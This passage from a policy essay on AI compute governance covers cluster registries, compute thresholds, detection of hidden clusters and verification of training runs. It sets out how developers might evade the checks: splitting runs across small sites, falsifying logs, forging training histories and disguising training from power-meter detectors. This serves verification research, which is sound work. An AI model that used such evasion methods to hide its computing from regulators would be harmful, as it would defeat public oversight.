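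A threshold that low would be hard to police. According to the treaty's commentary, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but it is uncertain whether those with 1,000 are. A threshold of 10,000 H100s, or about 10^19 FLOP/s, is a reasonable compromise for a domestic rule. A hidden cluster just below it would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP at the example's 16-bit speeds, or half as long at 8-bit speeds. That is slow in an industry where competitors are a few months apart, and it gives others more time to notice the cluster.

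Every site above 10^19 FLOP/s could have a short entry listing its owner, location and power capacity. The higher threshold could still apply to full entries, which companies would file if their sites total at least 10^20 FLOP/s. The rules would need to define carefully what counts towards that total.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer owns four sites with 25,000 H100s each. If the regulator assesses each site alone, none reaches the threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, although together they have about that capacity. The treaty's test of whether chips are networked to work together would cover the sites if they shared a training run, but the regulator would have to know about the run to apply it. A simpler rule is to add up all sites under the same beneficial owner, whether or not they are networked. Companies would have to list some sites that never work together, but this would take little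 work because they already know what they own.

Even then the developer could fall just below the threshold. The H100's exact rating is 989 trillion operations per second, so the developer's 100,000 chips total 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 1% too low. Any sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. With short entries from 10^19 FLOP/s upwards, the regulator would at least know that the four sites exist and who controls them.

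Rented clusters are the normal case, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. The owner registers a rented cluster once, however often its customers change. But a developer could rent 60,000 chips from one cloud company and 40,000 from another, and neither company would see its total use. It could also have two subsidiaries rent the same chips in turn. The regulator therefore has to add up each customer's use across affiliates, providers and time.

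Cloud companies already keep much of the information a registry needs. Heim and colleagues point out that they have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. A provider can use these to measure how much compute a customer consumed, and probably to tell large-scale training from inference. It cannot learn what data went into a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Executive Order 14110 had begun to require providers to identify foreign customers and report their training of highly capable models. Heim and colleagues would extend record keeping to domestic customers at frontier scale. They would also cover companies that supply their own compute, so the registry would list a developer with its own data centres as both provider and customer.

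A workable unit for these records is the H100-hour, one H100 running for one hour. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 16-bit speeds and about half that at 8-bit speeds. If providers reported every large customer's hours and the regulator questioned any customer whose total passed 25 million in twelve months, a run of 10^26 FLOP within that period could avoid questioning only at a utilisation above 56%. Many of the customers questioned would be doing something else, so a high total would justify a question but not a finding of violation.

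Chips in a cluster used mainly for inference can usually also train models, and a company can switch them over without moving any machines. Registration should therefore depend on what a cluster could do, with its current use recorded in a separate field that the operator keeps up to date. Inference is also part of some training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the scores given to them. If an inference cluster produces those attempts, the operations it uses to do so belong in the total for the training run.

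How a registry counts later training matters most when a developer improves an existing model instead of starting again. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then adds two rounds of reinforcement learning at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP each. No single run reaches the declaration threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training, and applies a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP to further training of existing models. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a model it already covered. Neither round in this example would have reached that threshold. The safest rule is to add the compute used to train each model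 to that of the model it came from, and to require the developer to declare it before the running total passes 10^26 FLOP.

A registry needs a way to avoid requiring a new filing for every small revision to a registered model. McKernon and colleagues group related models into families and ask for a complete new submission when a version exceeds the family's most capable member by 20% in size, compute or data. On a literal reading, a developer could release four versions, each 19% larger than the last, and end with a model about twice as large as the original without triggering this requirement. Their time limits would eventually stop this, since a model deployed more than two years after the family's first registration must start a new family. The registry could catch the growth much sooner by comparing each version with the last complete submission.

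Simple addition works poorly for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If a registry added the teacher's full compute to every student's total, thousands of small models distilled from frontier systems would count as frontier runs. If it added none, a developer could pass on much of an undeclared model's ability through a run too small to notice. A sensible middle course is to count the compute used to train the student and to generate its training data from the teacher, and to require the developer to name the teacher. The teacher's name would matter more than the compute figure, because an inspector could use it to trace the large run. The regimes that Ansari reviewed had no independent means of detecting distillation used to get round a threshold, so for now this field would rest largely on the developer's word.

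### Compute as a proxy for danger

All these rules assume that a model's compute is some indication of its danger, but that connection weakens as algorithms improve. The draft treaty, published in late 2025, estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and calls models of this scale near-frontier. Both figures are at most a twentieth of the declaration threshold in the example.

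The way developers spend compute has also changed. DeepSeek built R1 by further training its V3 model, mainly with reinforcement learning. V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the treaty, and the rounded figures imply that the later training added about a third to the total. This is a rough estimate for one model, and developers seldom publish how they divide compute between stages, so it doesn't establish a trend. But a registry limited to the initial run would have missed the stage that turned V3 into a reasoning model. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which no training threshold counts.

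As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models, and as algorithms improve, dangerous models can fall below it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. The draft treaty sets its own limit low as a buffer against algorithmic progress, but a single number cannot both provide that buffer and affect only a few frontier systems.

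Pistillo and colleagues reply that a compute threshold should be a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and that regulators need a way to update it. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but nobody can yet predict with confidence what an untrained model will be able to do. For this reason, the treaty's drafters say, they settle for limiting compute although they would prefer to limit capabilities.

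This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the developer of a harmless model would only have to declare it and perhaps have it examined. It is less persuasive about the dangerous models that a threshold misses, because those are not examined. McKernon and colleagues reduce that risk by requiring registration if a model meets any one of several tests: 10^26 FLOP, 10^14 tokens (pieces of text) of training data, 10^12 active parameters, or only 10^23 FLOP when the model specialises in a dangerous field such as biological weapons. The extra tests depend on facts inside the developer's own systems, which are harder for a regulator to confirm than a count of chips. The answer also doesn't apply to the treaty itself, which bans models above its upper threshold.

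In the example, crossing 10^26 FLOP only obliges a developer to make a declaration, so the filter argument holds. But rivals have a further reason to care about efficiency, because a developer with better algorithms could lawfully take the lead without ever crossing the threshold. As algorithms improve, a clean record would therefore reassure rivals less each year. Revising the threshold regularly would help. If some developers already dispute the regulator's authority, they will have less to object to if the timetable and method are fixed in advance than if officials can lower the threshold at will.

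### Who should see the entries

If the registry were fully public, rivals could check it themselves instead of relying on the regulator. A developer that heard of a large chip delivery could look for the matching entry, and so could journalists, suppliers and former employees. But the registry would also reveal every company's capacity, which Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests may make a close race more dangerous. McKernon and colleagues add that publishing the locations of data centres and the names of people with access to models could help thieves and saboteurs.

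A registry open only to the regulator avoids these harms, and McKernon and colleagues expect developers to resist it less. How much it reassures rivals depends on how far they trust the regulator. A developer that considers the regulator biased or incompetent will learn little from being told that everyone else has registered, and it cannot check the registry for omissions itself.

McKernon and colleagues propose a model registry in which officials see the full entry, while the public can look up only whether a developer has registered a particular model. A cluster registry could work the same way. Anyone could enter an address and learn whether the site is registered, who operates it and when an inspector last confirmed the entry. Chip counts, tenants and bandwidth would stay confidential. This would reveal little about the largest sites, many of which are already public knowledge, and it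 would let rivals contribute what they know without seeing one another's capacity. Rivals who distrust the regulator could also check its list against sites they have found themselves.

A lookup that finds no entry for a site is harder to interpret. The site may be too small to require registration, may contain no AI chips, or may be an undeclared cluster, and a rival cannot tell which from outside.

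## Finding clusters that were never registered

Perfect checks on registered clusters achieve little if a developer can train on an unregistered one. Suppose inspectors are certain to catch a violation on a registered cluster but have only a 15% chance of finding an unregistered one in time. That chance is too low to deter a developer from cheating on an unregistered cluster, because in the earlier calculation even the heavy penalty deterred cheating only when the chance of detection was at least 20%.

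Gaps in the registry also limit how far a willing developer can trust the others. If each of its three rivals has even a 10% chance of having a hidden cluster, the developer can be at most 73% confident that all three are complying, as in the earlier example.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its declared nuclear material. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad during the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings outside the routine inspections. A plant at Tarmiya had no security fence and drew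 its power through buried cables, so aerial photographs revealed little about its purpose.

The routine inspections had accounted for the material Iraq declared, which was all they were set up to do. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt on top of their existing agreements. A state that adopts it must report more, including some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

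A compute regulator could copy the wider reporting and access, but it has no equivalent of the samples. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards, whereas a training run leaves little behind once its owner has wiped the disks and moved the chips. The regulator therefore needs to find a hidden cluster while it is running or, preferably, during construction. It has one advantage over the IAEA, because a national law can bind every company, while the Additional Protocol binds only the states that accept it.

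### Counting the chips

The most direct way to look for hidden clusters is to compare the number of chips in existence with the number in the registry:

unexplained remainder = chips made − chips registered − chips retired

A domestic regulator would also subtract exports and chips in sites too small to register.

AI 2040's *Plan A*, a proposal for an American and Chinese deal to avoid a race to superintelligence, depends on a count of this kind. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments would find the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The 98.5% figure is a forecast that assumes the governments cooperate. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents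 by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate, so the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000, three times the size of the cluster in the example.

The stock has grown since then. Manufacturers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued for two more quarters, the stock reached about 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated that the whole stock grew 2.6-fold over a year, which gives about 31 million.

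| Date | Estimated stock, in H100-equivalents | Untracked at 1.5% | Equivalent in example clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 300,000 | 3 |
| Mid-2026 | 31 to 33 million | 465,000 to 495,000 | Almost 5 |
| End of 2026, if growth continues | 53 million | 795,000 | Almost 8 |

Tracking a fixed percentage of chips becomes less reassuring as the stock grows, because the number left unexplained grows too. To leave fewer than 100,000 of 53 million chips unexplained, a regulator would have to track more than 99.8% of them. But unexplained chips matter only if one developer could gather enough of them to train a large model, so chips scattered among thousands of universities and small firms would not be a threat.

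Public estimates are too imprecise to reveal a small number of missing chips. Suppose manufacturers have made 33 million chips, and owners have registered 32 million and retired 500,000. That leaves 500,000 unaccounted for, but a 5% error in the production figure would be 1.65 million chips, more than three times as many. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of most 90% intervals is about twice the lower bound. The database also leaves out smaller manufacturers and does not count retirements. It is meant for following the industry's growth and is good enough for that.

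Serial numbers would solve much of this problem, because the remainder would then be a list of particular chips, each with a last known buyer. Many chips would still be on the list for innocent reasons. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation, sometimes passing through a company that assembles servers. At sales of about 7 million H100-equivalents a quarter, a one-month delay would put more than 2 million in transit at any time, so assemblers and warehouses would have to confirm what they hold. The draft treaty's rule on certifying the destruction of scrapped chips would also matter, because falsely reporting only 2% of the mid-2026 stock as destroyed would hide some 600,000 H100-equivalents.

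Ownership is concentrated, which makes the count easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports an Epoch estimate that more than 70% is in the United States. An American regulator could therefore account for much of the world's stock by checking the records of a few companies. But Google and Meta also develop frontier models, so their rivals would want more evidence than the companies' own statements.

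Smuggling to China is the best evidence of how well a determined buyer can evade sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to remain untracked. Indictments and press investigations account for just under 300,000, and courts have not yet tested most of those allegations. The rest depends on an assumption about how much smuggling is discovered. Epoch's central value is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

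Two of the cases suggest what a regulator could look for. American prosecutors allege that one customer of the server maker Supermicro bought far more servers than it could store or use, and that most of them went on to China. Comparing its purchases with its floor space and power supply could have revealed the mismatch. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company counted every chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A discrepancy of 50,000 chips would justify a visit, even if the explanation proved innocent.

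A developer hiding chips in its own country would not have to get them past customs, but it would still need to order them in someone else's name.

### Looking for buildings

A developer that buys its chips through a front company still has to house them somewhere. Epoch AI's map of AI data centres gives an idea of how much an outsider can find without legal powers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts with sources such as company announcements, news stories, social media posts and existing databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

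Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Researchers sometimes also use thermal images from drones to help determine when a site has started operating. Heat is difficult to conceal because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat.

To estimate a site's capacity, Epoch counts the cooling units and measures their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, converts those measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. The power available to the computing equipment, or IT power, is then:

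IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power needed for each chip and its supporting hardware gives the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, the model estimated that seven cooling towers had a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

The true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, because the same equipment can run at different settings. A site that appears to hold 100,000 chips might therefore hold 50,000 or 200,000. In practice, estimates have been closer, at 77% to 118% of the reference values, although Epoch used some of those values to tune the model. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because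 it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres can each house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external fans to count.

Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In September, the map had covered 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In November 2025, it covered about 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered at the 13 sites it covered, so about 85% was missing. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom* mistakenly reported that obscure facilities missing from the map made up roughly 15% of AI compute that month.

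Most of that missing compute was probably not hidden. Epoch prioritises large sites, covers the United States more fully than other countries and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. The gap exists partly because the research is unfinished and partly because some sites are hard to find, so it doesn't measure how much compute an owner could conceal.

Epoch acknowledges that it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, and newer chips are bringing the example cluster into that range. Epoch treats one Nvidia B200 as about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 40,000 B200s would match 100,000 H100s. At 1 to 1.2 kilowatts per chip, and with Epoch's allowance for supporting hardware, the B200s would draw about 70 to 84 megawatts before cooling, compared with about 128 for the H100s.

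A regulator could fill some of these gaps with records that Epoch cannot demand. Electricity companies could report every large customer and every request for a big new connection. Local authorities could pass on the air-quality permits that data centres normally need for their diesel generators. These permits state how much power each generator can supply. Several sources together are more reliable than one. Epoch has six sources for the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and their estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

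These records would also turn up aluminium smelters, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres, so a high electricity bill would only justify asking what the power is used for. A regulator would also need to check more than one jurisdiction's records. According to Jacobs, xAI powered its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines across the border in Mississippi. A search of Tennessee's permits alone would have missed the turbines.

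The time it takes to build a cluster helps the regulator. The sites Epoch tracked took 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of power after construction began. A smaller cluster would take less time, but land clearing, permits and grid requests could still give others months of warning before a 29-day run began. Converting an existing factory would give much less warning.

### Checking where a chip is

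A regulator can also use the chips themselves to locate them. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Signals travel about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the likely limit there is nearer 200 kilometres. Replies to several servers place the chip in the area where the circles around those servers overlap.

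An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but it cannot speed up the signal to make the chip seem nearer. The main danger, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is that someone extracts the chip's key. A device near the server could then answer for a chip on another continent.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites a Tech Times report of a figure from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not to distinguish a registered data centre from an undeclared one across town. A chip that stopped replying might be more informative, because the regulator would know its serial number and where to start looking, though the chip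 could have broken or lost its connection.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, citing Reuters, described it as optional software that infers location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. By early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the system, called Fleet Intelligence, to get official partner status. Enrolment remained voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every user's location data, according to Tom's Hardware.

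On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to provide location information for government audits (The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Reuters described the location technology as a way to stop illegal diversion, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalty for refusing.

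The tool covers just over 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, they would make up less than 1% of the world's stock in mid-2026. The tool can read data from Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100, but only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support the signed proof of identity, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The new requirement also doesn't apply to neoclouds in the United States, so it would not help an American regulator find a cluster that an American developer had hidden there.

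The Chip Security Act has the same limitation, because it covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for those chips. Companies would also have to report signs of tampering. Commerce could choose "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination, or another mechanism such as location checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. This is a good objection, because auditors who give plenty of notice can confirm that chips are present on the day, but not where they were the week before.

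According to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval on 3 December 2026 needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for more than half a century. The Act would help a domestic registry mainly through its chip accounts, because the more exported chips the government can confirm are still abroad, the fewer it has to explain at home. But the committee's version made a full record of exported chips' locations and users optional.

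### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could divide a run among many small clusters instead of building one conspicuous one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that could take part in such a run. Twenty of these sites would match the example cluster. Each would draw about 6.4 megawatts before cooling if it used H100s, and would fall below the proposed 10,000-chip threshold for a short registry entry. The developer would still have to register them under the rule that adds up sites with the same beneficial owner, but it might put them under different names to hide the shared ownership.

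The usual obstacle to splitting a training run among separate groups of chips is communication. In ordinary training, chips combine their results after every step, which requires very fast links. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of chips work alone for about 500 steps before combining their updates. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), each stored in two bytes. A full update is then two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If a step takes ten seconds, sending an update after every step would make the run take about 17 times as long, while sending one after every 500 steps would add only about 3%.

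Public demonstrations of training over the internet started far below frontier scale. In November 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect completed a 10-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens by contributors on three continents. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the declaration threshold. It would be unwise to treat that figure as a ceiling, because it is old for such a fast-moving field and is little evidence of what a large company could do with good private links between its own sites.

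A developer that cheats by spreading its chips across many sites also needs more leases, power contracts and staff, and each site is another chance for someone to notice. If each of the twenty sites independently had a 5% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 64%. At 2% each, it would be 33%. But finding one site of 5,000 chips would not reveal the other nineteen, and an inspector might not realise that it was part of anything larger.

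Spreading chips across small sites hampers satellite searches much more than it hampers chip accounting, because 100,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the accounts however many buildings they occupy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends monitoring both chips and data centres but relying mainly on the chips.

### People who know

The same paper considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. They can reveal things that no satellite image or sales record shows, such as who is really using a building. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know that a site should be in the registry. If 50 people know, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in any month, the chance of at least one report over a year of construction is about 45%. If only 10 people know, it falls to 11%.

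A developer hiding a cluster would try to involve few people, and an electrician who connects servers normally has no reason to wonder whether they are registered. The public lookup described earlier would let such workers check. Some reports of unregistered clusters would be mistaken, and a rival might send false ones to cause trouble, so the regulator would need to check a report against power or sales records before acting.

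Several imperfect methods can together give a useful chance of detection. If chip accounts, searches for buildings and insiders each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a hidden cluster in time, the combined probability would be about 66%. By the earlier formula, that would deter a developer whose loss from being caught was at least about half its gain from cheating. But the chances are probably not independent, because a developer that buys through a front company and installs the chips in an old factory will probably also tell very few people. If all three methods tended to fail together, the combined probability could be close to 30%, and the loss would have to be more than twice the gain to deter cheating.

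## Checking what a registered cluster is used for

A registry gives the regulator a cluster's location and speed, but doesn't show whether its owner has used it for an undeclared training run above 10^26 FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into two checks. The regulator has to confirm that the operator's declared work took place as described, and that the declaration covers everything the cluster did. Both checks are necessary because a developer could describe one run honestly and leave out another.

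| Method | What a good result shows | What the regulator must trust | Can it be used today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and seals | How much hardware is present, or that it is switched off | The inspectors and the seals | Yes |
| Operator logs | What the operator says it ran | The operator | Yes, as a declaration |
| Power metering | Whether power use fits the declared work | The meter, and the recordings or models of normal use | For rough totals; spotting training is experimental |
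| Network monitoring | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | The monitoring devices | No, it is at the design stage |
| Re-running sampled work | That a declared job is genuine | The separate cluster that repeats it | With willing developers, but not yet against forgery |
| Cryptographic reports from chips | Which software a chip ran | The chip's designer, its maker and its secret keys | In part, but not for whole frontier clusters |

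### What counts and logs can establish

An inspector can count the chips at a site, compare their serial numbers with the registry, and put seals on the racks and cables. Breaking a seal leaves evidence that the inspector can find at the next visit, so the count stays valid between visits. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now.

The chip count limits how much computation a cluster could have done, but the limit is too loose to enforce the rule in the example. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%. If a regulator knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the total is uncertain by about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough to hide an entire run above the threshold.

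Seals are more conclusive for chips that should not be running at all. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify well enough, and inspectors would then check that the chips stayed off. That would be a drastic demand on a company that may have done nothing wrong, but a domestic regulator could reasonably seal chips that are in storage or awaiting sale.

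Software can pick out training jobs from the usage records that cloud companies already keep, which would narrow down what a cluster might be used for. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where operators cooperate. Counters inside the chips give more detail. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings taken once a second to identify training with 98.2% accuracy, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

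The operator also controls the counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that the operator could report readings it never took, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. A log is therefore best treated as a declaration to be checked by other methods. Logs can still help deter violations if the law penalises false entries, because a developer that falsifies them then risks a second offence.

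### Shavit's scheme

Much of the research on stronger checks builds on a scheme from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A frontier model is too large for one chip, so during training each chip holds part of the model's weights (its parameters). Under the scheme, the chip's built-in software would copy those weights to storage at random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average. It would also keep a hash of each copy, a short code calculated from the weights. The developer could not substitute different weights later, because their hash would not match.

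The developer would keep a full history of every training run, with copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes of model weights stored on them. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and a training history that leads to them. Failing to produce a history would count against the developer. Inspectors could tell from a genuine history how large the run was.

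Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. Even at full speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 39,000 H100s to finish in 30 days, so a chip chosen at random from a cluster of 100,000 has at least a 39% chance of having taken part. A participating chip has a 95% chance of having recorded its weights during that time. Each inspection therefore has about a 37% chance of finding a record of the run, and six inspections a month give:

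1 − 0.63^6 ≈ 94%

Across ten million H100s, a 90% chance of detection would take about 7,600 chip inspections a year. Shavit expects one inspector to inspect at least 1,000 chips a year, so eight inspectors could do the work.

These odds apply only to training that continues past the threshold. A record from early in a run is weak evidence, because the developer could have stopped soon afterwards. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs at least twice the size the regulator is looking for. To be confident of catching a run of 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would have to look for runs half that size. Monthly sampling might also find a 29-day run only after it had finished, so Shavit proposes looking for even smaller runs and inspecting chips continually.

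A developer might also submit a false training history. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the training steps up to the next copy, and check that the result was close to that copy. The two need not be identical, because hardware introduces small errors. If a history had 1,000 segments between saved copies and 50 were false, repeating 60 segments chosen at random would give a 96% chance of including at least one of the false ones.

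Sixty segments are 6% of the run, so if the original used 100,000 chips for 29 days, the inspectors would need 6,000 similar chips for the same 29 days. Shavit would put these chips in a trusted cluster that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection, so that inspectors can repeat the work without seeing the developer's data. Inspectors could check inference in a similar way by repeating a sample of queries and comparing the answers. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control the small variations that would otherwise make the answers harder to compare.

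The main weakness is that nobody has proved a developer couldn't forge a convincing training history. By 2023, researchers had already found ways around the original version of the re-running test. Shavit assumes that a violator might be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the real run. One safeguard is to make developers commit to their data and settings before training starts. It is unclear how to apply this to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training. This is a serious gap for models such as DeepSeek's R1, which depend on reinforcement learning.

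Shavit also had no straightforward way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and so would exempt some chips from keeping records until there is one. Until then, an inspector could vouch only for the chips a developer had agreed to include.

Developers could try parts of the scheme now. Shavit suggests that responsible companies publish hashes of their training histories and help one another check them. This would show rivals that the declared runs were genuine, but it would not rule out undeclared ones.

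### Signed reports and network taps

The records in Shavit's scheme are only as reliable as the chip software that makes them. Some chips can already show which software they started with by signing a report of it with a secret key, as in the location checks. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, mainly to reassure cloud customers. Ansari noted in April 2026 that the protected mode behind these reports did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

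*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate processor that would issue "receipts" recording which data a chip processed and what it did with them. The receipts could show how a finished model was produced, and some versions of the processor could also halt forbidden work. According to Ansari, nobody had yet manufactured this design or tested it against physical attack. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

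Rivals would also care who designed the chip. Google designs the TPUs it trains its models on, so a competitor that accepted signed reports from those chips would be trusting Google. Shavit recognises that a chipmaker and a developer could work together to disable the records, and recommends that chipmakers use published designs for the security components so that outsiders can examine them.

Network monitoring relies less on the chips. The regulator attaches a tap, which copies the data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes placing taps where data enter and leave the data centre. A gateway would hash all the traffic and record when it passed, and the operator would later have to show that its declared jobs accounted for the traffic.

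Baker and colleagues would also tap the links between chips. The regulator would first have to check that the taps recorded everything, and the developer would have to check that they leaked nothing. Some versions could work on existing clusters, but the strongest would need new hardware beside the chips. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the basic problem of confirming from a cluster's internal traffic that it ran only the declared job.

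### Detecting training from a building's power supply

A power meter doesn't depend on the chips' reports or on access to the developer's code. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm because the mix of customers' requests keeps changing.

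Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a power meter on an entire facility could detect the rhythm of training. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power use of data centres in which one large job had 90% of the computing power and several small training jobs had the rest. A detector then had to classify the large job as training or inference from five minutes of readings.

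The rhythm of a real training run speeds up and slows down, so the detector tracked it with a technique from sonar. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector identified at least 96% of training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of inference samples. A simpler test, which looked for a fixed rhythm, found 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those whose rhythm varied moderately. Two meter readings a second were sufficient, but with one reading a second the detector found only 33% of runs.

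Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of concealing training. Most made little difference to the detector. The most effective one hid training in 73% of the five-minute samples, but a long run provides many samples. When the detector combined them, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole test, it caught 44% of runs concealed this way within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

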